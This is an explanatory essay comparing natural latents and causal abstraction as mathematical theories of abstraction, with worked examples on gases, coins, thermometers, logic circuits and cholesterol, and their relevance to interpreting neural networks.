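# Natural latents and causal abstraction as rival foundations for a theory of abstraction in AI

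## What a theory of abstraction must explain, and the concepts both sides use

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of the detail and still supports reliable predictions. Temperature is the usual example. A litre of gas holds about $10^{22}$ particles, each with its own position and velocity. Measuring them all is impossible and, for most purposes, unnecessary. Temperature measures the particles' average kinetic energy, and combined with the volume and amount of gas, it is enough to predict the pressure. Street maps are also abstractions, as is the convention on a computer chip that 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, an example from the researcher John Wentworth's early post *What is Abstraction?*

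Two mathematical frameworks, *natural latents* and *causal abstraction*, are attempts to define exactly what makes such a description good. Both have supporters among people who want to understand the internals of AI systems. Both use the gas as a model case, but each describes different features of it.

### Two questions about one gas

If two physicists who have never met put thermometers into opposite ends of a tank of gas at equilibrium, they get the same reading. Once the temperature is known, knowing the detailed motions at one end barely helps in predicting those at the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from these two facts. Any modest chunk of the gas yields a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos destroys nearly everything else that distant chunks might have had in common. It is therefore unsurprising if observers with different histories all end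 up with the concept of temperature. The general question, which we can call the question of convergence, is why different minds settle on the same summary of the world.

We can predict the effect of heating the tank in two ways. The long way is to work out how every particle's motion changes and then compute the new temperature and pressure from the motions. The short way is to reason about temperature and pressure directly. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) ask when the short way gives the same answer as the long one. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) raise the same issue for brains, which can be described by neurons firing or by beliefs and desires, and for elections, which can be described by single voters or by voting blocs. Both papers address the question of correctness, which is when a simple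 account of a system's workings is right.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as an important variable for the risk of heart disease. Anyone could measure it, and everyone meant the same thing by it. But total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and on the current consensus LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, which is why, as Rubenstein and colleagues recount, some trials found that higher cholesterol was bad for patients and others found that it was good. People had converged on a concept that was useless for predicting how a change of diet would affect the heart.

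Each question is also harder than the gas example suggests. Explaining convergence, for example, takes more than defining an abstraction as whatever answers some chosen set of queries. Under that definition, any map is an abstraction of any territory, since one can always choose queries that the map happens to answer. Wentworth raises this objection against his own definition in *What is Abstraction?*. A commenter there supplies a good test case, in which a DNA sequence is called "ana" if its MD5 hash (a scrambled number computed from the sequence) is prime. The concept is precise, and an experiment can check whether it applies, but almost nobody would ever have a use for it. A theory of convergence has to explain why minds arrive at temperature and not at "ana".

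The difficulty with correctness is saying what it means to change a summary. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out that one could in principle set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) gives the example of a single molecule with an absurdly high velocity. No thermostat does either, but the
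words "set the temperature" allow both. Beckers and his co-authors also doubt that it means anything to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume fixed. The summary also holds only within limits. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compare the ideal gas law with a simulation of 128 interacting particles, using dense gas and cold gas as cases in which a sound test ought to reject the law.

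### Why this matters for AI

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in one sense people already know every causal fact about such a network, because its developers can print out all the weights. But they lack an account that a person can follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by reverse-engineering the network's internals into a transparent algorithm, and they need a way to tell a faithful account from one that is merely plausible. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also describes a practical hope, that someone who knows the high-level computation could translate a change in it into a change to particular neurons, and so steer the model.

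*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from Wentworth and Lorell's research programme, treats reducing a network to a simpler circuit as the conceptually easy part. It argues that most of the value for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) would come from matching structures inside the network to things in the world that people also have concepts for. The essay makes the same point about goals, under the name of the Pointers Problem. People cared about friends and trees long before anyone knew of the quantum fields that make them up. A machine that is to pursue human goals therefore needs its own version of those concepts, and its owners need some reason to think that the versions match.

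In practice the two needs are hard to separate. If a researcher finds a pattern inside a language model and labels it "deception", the label is of little use unless the pattern both matches what people mean by the word and plays a part in producing the model's answers.

### Two camps that seldom meet

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell work on convergence. They ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into those of any other agent that makes the same predictions. Their answer relies on the natural latent, which is roughly a variable that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common and that an observer can work out from either part alone.

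The causal abstraction camp studies what makes an abstraction correct. Its work grew out of papers by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern, and Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and others later applied it to neural networks. In outline, its test is whether intervening on a system and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also applies causal abstraction to the old philosophical problem of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

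The two literatures seldom address each other. None of the five references in Wentworth and Lorell's paper is to work on causal abstraction. The closest is Judea Pearl's textbook on causality, which is a standard source in causal abstraction research, but they cite it for its notation. There seems to be no published direct comparison of the two frameworks, so making one means drawing on the primary papers and the few texts that touch on both.

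### Probability and information

An invented example can introduce the mathematics behind natural latents. A tank of gas is either hot or cold, with equal probability. A thermometer at each end shows the correct state 90% of the time, and the two thermometers' errors are independent.

A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values. For the two readings it looks like this:

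| | Thermometer 2: hot | Thermometer 2: cold |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1: hot | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Thermometer 1: cold | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The 0.41 for two hot readings is the chance that the gas is hot and both thermometers are right ($0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.405$) plus the chance that it is cold and both are wrong ($0.005$). The readings are the *observables*, the variables whose joint distribution two agents agree on. The state of the gas is a *latent*, an unobserved variable in an agent's model that helps explain the observables. Agents can agree on the whole table and still explain it differently. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a large, messy neural network.

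Two variables are *independent* if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The readings are not independent, because each is "hot" half the time, but seeing "hot" on thermometer 1 raises the probability of "hot" on thermometer 2 from 0.5 to 0.82. The readings are, however, *conditionally independent* given the state of the gas. If the gas is hot, each thermometer shows "hot" with probability 0.9 and both do with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so one reading doesn't help someone who already knows the state predict the other.

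*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

The state of the gas has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. *Conditional entropy*, $H(Y|X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. After a single reading, the odds on the state of the gas are nine to one, so $H(\text{state}\,|\,\text{reading})$ is 0.47 bits. When $H(Y|X)$ is zero, $X$ determines $Y$ completely, and when it is small, $X$ almost does. Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy to make "almost" precise. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median (in effect, whichever side came up more often), then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, and most of that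 comes from the possibility that the coin is very nearly fair.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$. One reading provides 0.53 bits of information about the gas and 0.32 bits about the other reading.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how badly one distribution, $Q$, stands in for another, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

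The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and in general swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value. If $P$ is the table above and $Q$ puts 0.25 in every cell, as if the thermometers were independent, the divergence is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information between the readings, because mutual information is the divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. Wentworth and Lorell grade approximate claims in the same way. They write down the distribution that would hold if a latent made the observables exactly independent, then measure the actual distribution's divergence from it in bits.

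### Causal models and interventions

The four numbers in the table contain no information about what causes what, so we can't use them alone to predict what happens when someone changes a reading. Suppose someone holds a lit match to thermometer 1, far enough from the gas not to warm it, and thermometer 1 now shows "hot". The chance that thermometer 2 shows "hot" is still 0.5, whereas it would have risen to 0.82 if we had seen thermometer 1 show "hot" without the match.

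A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, discarding that variable's rule and keeping all the others. As Rubenstein and colleagues put it, an ordinary statistical model implies one joint distribution, while a causal model implies a family of them, one for each intervention. Each intervention is supposed to stand for something a person could at least in principle do. In their example, setting "the bulb is lit" to zero might mean flipping the switch or unscrewing the bulb.

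Geiger, Harding and Icard use a small logic circuit with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ equals $A_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$ and 0 otherwise. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so $C$ is 0. If we intervene by setting $B_2$ to 1 regardless of its inputs, $C$ becomes 1 but $A_3$ and $A_4$ still differ, because an intervention changes what lies downstream of it and nothing upstream.

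The same circuit helps to explain why a correct causal model does not settle whether observers will converge. Geiger, Harding and Icard replace $B_2$ with a variable that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and $C$ then copies it. Either version translates into the other without loss, and each is a proper causal model of the system, given a suitable choice of which manipulations count as basic. The concepts introduced so far do not determine which version an independent observer would choose.

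Researchers in causal abstraction compare levels of description using two causal models, a *low-level model* of the detailed system and a *high-level model* of the proposed summary. *Factored space models* (2024) offers a reason for keeping the two models separate. An ordinary causal graph has no good place for a variable that other variables fully determine. For example, a flame causes a gas to warm up, but the motions of the gas particles fully determine its temperature without causing it in that sense.

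A neural network is already a causal model, or nearly one. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit computes a number, its *activation*, by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and passing it through a simple function. The activations are the model's variables and these formulas are its rules. The model is deterministic because the input determines every activation. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* that reading a network this way gives a definite meaning to intervening on its computation, but does not imply that the network has discovered causes in the outside world.

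Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a network of thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units and an output. In the first layer, two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and the other two do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Both units of a pair are therefore zero exactly when their inputs match. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the fourth unit has activation 1 and the other three have 0. If we set the fourth unit to 0, every later unit takes the value it would have had on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. This corresponds to setting $B_2$ to 1 in the circuit they offer as a correct summary of the network.

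Researchers can carry out the same operation on networks of realistic size. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress that this is unusual, because nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables of the weather, a brain or an economy with perfect precision. Recent experimental work assumes the causal reading. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, which wrap around as the months do, and represents both the hypothesised algorithm and the network as causal models. *Parasite Features* (2026) does the same in its general definitions.

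## The case for natural latents

Two agents can make identical predictions without sharing any concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Yet small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already singled out much the same candidate meanings as the adults around them. Wentworth and Lorell describe one kind of concept that must carry over from one mind to another, and they prove that, under their assumptions, no other kind is guaranteed to.

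The setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of gas. The agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They also agree on how to divide what they see into $X_1$ and $X_2$, an assumption that later causes problems. They may disagree about anything else. Alice explains the observables with a latent $\Lambda_A$ and Bob with a latent $\Lambda_B$, and each latent must account for everything the two observables have in common. The question is when Alice can be certain, knowing nothing more about Bob, that her latent is a function of his.

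### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell use an art project to introduce the two conditions in an informal essay. One person draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy with the purple lines erased. The friend adds new purple lines at random. Someone who knows the green lines learns nothing about the second picture by studying the first, and anyone can see the green lines in either picture.

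The first of these properties is mediation. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Few real latents achieve this exactly. The approximate version puts a limit on the divergence from perfect independence:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(X_1, X_2, \Lambda)\,\|\,P(\Lambda)\,P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)\big) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}}$$

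With two observables, the left-hand side equals the *conditional mutual information* $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, which is the information one observable still gives about the other once $\Lambda$ is known. The independence only has to hold within the agent's own model, so Bob's latent qualifies if the observables are independent given that latent in Bob's model.

The second property is redundancy. A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work it out, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the approximate version, each observable may leave a little uncertainty:

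$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{\text{red}} \quad \text{for each } i$$

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The whole first picture, including its purple lines, mediates between the two pictures, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about it from the second. A constant is redundant, because nobody needs to look at anything to know its value. A natural latent must meet both conditions. In the earlier thermometer example, the state of the gas mediates perfectly between the two readings but is not redundant, because a single reading leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it.

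### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem links the two conditions. If $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another variable $R$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $R$. In an early post, Wentworth and Lorell explain the intuition by picturing the mediator as a pipe between the observables. Information can be at both ends only if it went through the pipe, so anyone who sees everything in the pipe can recover it.

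In the exact case, a short proof shows that the mediator $\Lambda$ determines the redundant latent $R$. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator, and let $p$ be the probability that $R = r$ when $\Lambda = \lambda$. Because $R$ is redundant, we can compute it as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$, and the two results always agree, so the probability that both equal $r$ is $p$. But the observables are independent given $\lambda$, so the two results are too, and the probability that both equal $r$ is also $p^2$. Therefore $p = p^2$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Once $\Lambda$ is known, every possible value of $R$ is either certain or impossible.

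The approximate case follows the same route with the errors added up. The uncertainty about $R$ that remains after learning $\Lambda$ splits into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that it wouldn't:

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) = I(R; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1, \Lambda)$$

The last term is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, because $X_1$ nearly determines $R$ without any help. The other term can only grow if we put $X_2$ alongside $R$, and the result splits again:

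$$I(R; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(R; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda)$$

The first piece on the right is the mediation error, at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. The second is at most the uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing $X_2$, which is again no more than $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. Altogether:

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They draw an arrow from the mediator to each observable, then add a copy of $R$ as a child of each observable. Each copy adds $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ to the error. In the resulting diagram, $R$ is independent of itself given the mediator, which is possible only if the mediator determines $R$.

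Suppose $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, meaning it is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest of those. In the art project, the whole first picture is a mediator but contains extra information, and the fact that a green line crosses the top left corner is redundant but leaves out most of the green lines. Only the complete set of green lines is both a mediator and redundant, up to a change of notation. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they carry the same information. If the conditions hold only approximately, each leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the other.

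### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Half of the answer to Alice's question follows immediately. If her latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, because Bob's is a mediator by assumption.

The other half is that nothing short of a natural latent will do. Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, and one thing he might use is $X_1$ itself. This is a perfectly legal mediator, since someone who already knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about it from $X_2$. For the guarantee to cover this case, $X_1$ alone must determine Alice's latent. Bob might equally use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too. Those two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent was already a mediator, so it is natural. (Without that assumption the argument would let in trivial latents. Any latent of Bob's determines a constant, but a constant explains nothing.)

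Together, the two halves form what we can call the translatability theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution over the observables, and each has a latent that mediates between those observables. Then Alice can be sure of translating her latent from Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to ensure that their concepts carry over to future theories. If Newtonian physics correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory explains everything those parts have in common, then any natural latent that a Newtonian physicist defined over them will be a function of the new theory's variables.

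The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that anyone could find or compute it. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the distribution over the observables. The error terms cover only mediation and redundancy, and Wentworth has acknowledged that small disagreements about the distribution can break the results. For example, Alice might believe that two disks hold identical copies of a random million-bit file, while Bob believes the same but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second disk holds unrelated noise. The divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is less than 0.002 bits, and almost no experiment would distinguish the two distributions. The file is an exact natural latent for Alice. Under Bob's distribution, however, the second disk leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the contents of the first. If Bob takes the contents of the second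 disk as his latent, he can't fully recover Alice's.

### Coins, gases and dice

Carol's coin is a test case for the central theorem. The mediator is the coin's unknown bias, which Carol thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The redundant variable is the median of her first batch of 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so the only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty from earlier, which remain when the median is predicted from the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell compute this figure by summing over all $1{,}001^2$ pairs of head counts, and a rough estimate agrees with it. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so about 6% of the time the coin is too close to fair for the second batch to determine the first batch's median. About 1 bit of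 uncertainty remains in those cases, which averages to about 0.06 bits overall.

The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the sharper bound is fairly tight.

The median is a good redundant variable, but it is not a natural latent because it is a poor mediator. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them.

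The gas comes closer to the ideal. Temperature is a natural latent over well-separated chunks of an isolated gas at equilibrium. Redundancy holds because any chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and mediation holds because of chaos. Wentworth and Lorell also consider a gas in a piston, where it can be heated, squeezed or topped up. One chunk then carries information about the temperature, pressure and density of the others. The natural latent includes all three, but any two are enough because the ideal gas law determines the third. If two such pistons push against each other, their pressures match but their temperatures and densities can differ, so pressure alone is the natural latent between them. If the pistons are instead in thermal contact, the natural latent is temperature. Physicists use the same variables in each case, which is encouraging for the theory. The cases also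 show that a natural latent always depends on the choice of parts.

The theorem's error bound can depend on how the data is divided into observables. Suppose a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. No single roll reveals the bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it, which satisfies a weaker form of redundancy, but the error bound under that weaker condition grows with the number of observables and is poor for 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, because each half gives a good estimate of the bias and the bound then adds only two error terms.

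Grouping observables can turn a bad approximate natural latent into a good one. In the thermometer example, using five thermometers at each end of the tank instead of one, and treating each group as a single observable, reduces the uncertainty about the state of the gas from 0.47 bits to 0.04. The readings are still independent given the state of the gas, so grouping doesn't weaken mediation.

### When an exact natural latent exists

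Many distributions have no natural latent, even approximately. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have none, because the flips are correlated through the bias and two flips are far too few to reveal it.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines on its own. Redundancy requires a feature of the first observable to equal a feature of the second with certainty, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Mediation requires that this shared feature account for all dependence between the observables.

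Suppose each observable is a string of two random bits, and the two strings always have the same first bit. Their joint distribution is:

| | $X_2$ = 00 | $X_2$ = 01 | $X_2$ = 10 | $X_2$ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| $X_1$ = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The nonzero probabilities form two blocks, and the natural latent is the block's label, here the shared first bit. Within each block, the strings are independent. The zeros outside the blocks are essential because, if every combination of values were possible, only a constant feature would be certain to match. A constant mediates only between observables that are already independent. The table for the two thermometers has no zeros, so it has no exact natural latent.

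Hardly anything outside mathematics has probabilities of exactly zero where an exact natural latent requires them. Two chunks of gas at equilibrium, for example, could in principle give different temperature estimates, though the chance is tiny. In practice the interesting natural latents are all approximate, so the theory's usefulness depends on how well it handles approximation.

### Noisy latents

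The bias of a coin presents a difficulty that isn't visible in the block example. A bias is a real number with infinitely many digits, and no batch of flips determines all of them, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ can never be small. Using the exact frequency of heads across all the flips instead is worse. Wentworth and Lorell point out that anyone who knows the total frequency and all but one of the flips can deduce the missing flip, so the last digits of the frequency create new dependencies between the flips.

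Their original definition from 2023 avoided this by using a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that, once we know one observable, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the latent, so $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1)$ and $I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2)$ must both be small. Latents that mediate and satisfy this condition are called *stochastic* natural latents, and those that mediate and satisfy the stricter condition on $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ are called *deterministic*. Stochastic natural latents can include noise. For example, one could consist of the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date, since the flips carry no information about the rainfall. Two such latents might include different noise, so neither has to be a function of the other. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell claimed only that Alice's latent could be "faithfully expressed" in Bob's terms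 in the March 2025 draft of their paper. In the September 2025 version, they use deterministic latents and claim that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

Stochastic latents remain useful because they are easier to find. A researcher can search a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It would help to know that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. This is easy to show in the exact case, because the distribution must have the block form, so we can discard the noise and keep the block label. A commenter on the project gave an example of what it might mean in the approximate case. A bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goose pimples. If both signs appear below roughly the same temperature, we can tell from either one whether the room is below that threshold, though not its exact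 temperature. The deterministic latent is whether the room is below the threshold.

A proof for the approximate case took more than a year. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for one in April 2025, and that August they published what they believed was a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe working through the argument for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw. One step could increase the error without limit, when it was supposed to increase it by a small multiple at most. They still believed the claim. In extensive numerical searches over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

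In August 2026 Lorell, after a month of work with frontier language models, produced a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. It establishes that there is a single constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent $\Lambda$, some deterministic function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2)\,\big]$$

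The first proof had $C = 1771$. Later proofs reduced $C$ to 96 and extended the result to any number of observables. Another proof shows that $C$ cannot be less than 1.948.

How much the theorem adds depends on $C$. As Harwood and Gillen note, a constant is always available as a deterministic latent, though a useless one. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the observables. The theorem is informative only when its bound is lower than that, which it isn't for Carol's two batches. The bias mediates perfectly, but each batch adds half a bit to what the other reveals about it, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor, however long the batches are. The stochastic errors therefore sum to 1 bit. With $C = 96$, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, while a constant latent has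 an error of only 3.9 bits. If the smallest valid $C$ is near 2, as the searches suggest, the bound would be about 2 bits, which would be informative even here. For now, the theorem establishes in principle that the noise in stochastic latents is never essential, which justifies building the theory on the cleaner deterministic definition.

### The choice of parts

Every result so far takes the division into $X_1$ and $X_2$ as given. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan argue in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) that this is a serious gap, because describing the same system differently can eliminate a natural latent.

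Their example has two particles on a line, which are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The two positions contain redundant information, since we can tell from either one which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. In that description, only the centre of mass carries information about the side. This removes the redundancy without losing information, because we can convert either description into the other.

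Changing the variables can eliminate every natural latent except a constant. Suppose two particles are both near $+1$ or both near $-1$, with equal probability, and each has a small, independent, bell-shaped scatter of the same width. Their positions share about 1 bit of information, and the side they are on is an excellent natural latent. Their centre of mass and distance vector, however, are completely independent, so the only natural latent over those two variables is a constant. If Alice observes the positions and Bob observes the centre of mass and distance vector, Bob has no connection to explain and no concept from which Alice's could be translated. The theorem's assumptions don't hold here because Alice and Bob have divided the world differently, so the example doesn't refute it.

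Wentworth's main reply is that physics supplies the division. Because causes act locally, the strongly preferred way to divide the world is into patches of space and time. Variables that mix the states of several distant patches are unnatural, and an agent's senses wouldn't produce such mixtures. We can still choose how to describe each patch, but mediation and redundancy depend only on the information in each observable, so rewriting $X_1$ in new units or coordinates doesn't affect them as long as the rewriting doesn't involve $X_2$.

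That is a good answer for the tank of gas, where the observers have a thermometer at each end and nobody has an instrument that directly measures the difference between distant chunks. The critics were not convinced that it holds in general. They thought a physicist could reasonably describe many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it. They also pointed out that many small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to one that involves the whole system.

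The informal essay by Wentworth and Lorell gives a second reply, for categories such as dogs, where the parts are properties instead of places. We can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, and each gives us much the same category. The essay proposes looking for categories that stay the same across a wide variety of such choices. A commenter objected that anyone who knows to look at fur and barks already has the concept of a dog. Wentworth answered that definitions can refer to each other without being empty, just as two equations in two unknowns can have a definite solution, and that standard clustering algorithms work this way. But he agreed that choosing the properties is a separate problem, and that the answer to it has to rely on robustness across choices.

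Robustness is not enough on its own. The same essay treats a wooden chair as a rigid body. We can tell roughly where the whole chair is from any piece of it, so position is a natural latent over the pieces, no matter which pieces we examine or how many. But if we describe the chair by its centre of mass and each piece's displacement from it, only the centre of mass gives the chair's position. We can't learn the position from the displacements, even if there are a million pieces. Choosing a wide variety of variables helps only if we have already ruled out the ones that mix the pieces together, so the second reply needs the first.

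Locality also leaves open how large the parts should be. We cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. The weaker condition, that we can drop any one atom and still recognise the dog, is far too easy to meet, since we could drop a great many. Wentworth has accepted that most everyday concepts need a condition between these two. The obvious candidate is that most small random samples of the atoms should suffice, but this also admits artificial codes that can be read from a sample even though a single atom carries no information. He has suggested that limiting how much information each part can hold might exclude such codes. Physicists know roughly how big a chunk of the gas must be to have a temperature, but for most concepts the theory does not yet have a rule for picking out the parts without relying on someone who already knows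 what to look for.

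## The case for causal abstraction: when one causal model summarises another

In causal abstraction, the researcher proposes a high-level model, and the theory provides a test of whether it correctly summarises the low-level one. The idea behind the test is simple, but it took several attempts to state precisely because early versions accepted summaries that nobody would want to call abstractions.

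### Two routes to one prediction

Rubenstein and colleagues connect the two models with two maps. The map $\tau$ turns each low-level state into a high-level state. For a gas, it takes the motions of all the particles and returns the temperature and pressure. The map $\omega$ turns each low-level intervention into a high-level one, so that a particular way of speeding up the particles becomes "set the temperature to 300 kelvin". The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention $i$,

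$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed system, work out the resulting distribution over its states, and summarise that distribution with $\tau$. On the right, we translate the intervention with $\omega$ and compute the high-level model's prediction.

The map $\omega$ must meet two conditions. First, every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that if the low-level interventions represent things people can do, the high-level ones do too. Second, the map must preserve order. If one intervention makes all the settings of another and adds more, as when someone removes a second light bulb after the first, its translation must include all the settings in the other's translation. Several low-level interventions can share a translation, which lets the high-level model be simpler. Applying one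 exact transformation after another gives an exact transformation.

The definition covers only *allowed* interventions because many low-level interventions have no sensible translation. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 people voting on a proposition, whose supporters can run up to two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total number of votes in favour. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33 voters, and the overall total with whether the proposition passes. If only interventions on the advertisements are allowed, the two routes agree. But if setting voter 3's vote to "yes" were also allowed, no high-level intervention would match it, because one vote does not fix the group's total.

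### Total cholesterol

The cholesterol trials show what happens when the two routes disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of heart disease equals LDL minus HDL, and consider two diets that set both levels:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Diet B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

A high-level model in which total cholesterol determines risk can give only one answer for a total of 200. The right answer is 100 for people on diet A and 0 for people on diet B, so no such model is an exact summary.

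A result about averages explains why the sum fails here and when a sum would work. Suppose each of $m$ effects $Y_i$ is a weighted sum of $n$ causes $X_j$ plus some noise $V_i$. If every cause has the same total effect $a$, adding up its weights across all the $Y_i$, then the average cause predicts the average effect exactly:

$$\bar{Y} = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{X} + \bar{V}$$

When causes have equal weights, their total is an exact summary, because it makes no difference which one we raise. In the cholesterol example it does matter, because LDL has a weight of $+1$ and HDL a weight of $-1$. The exact summary in that case is LDL minus HDL, and every diet that sets this difference to 100 produces a risk of 100. The total is just as easy to compute from a blood test, but it doesn't determine the risk.

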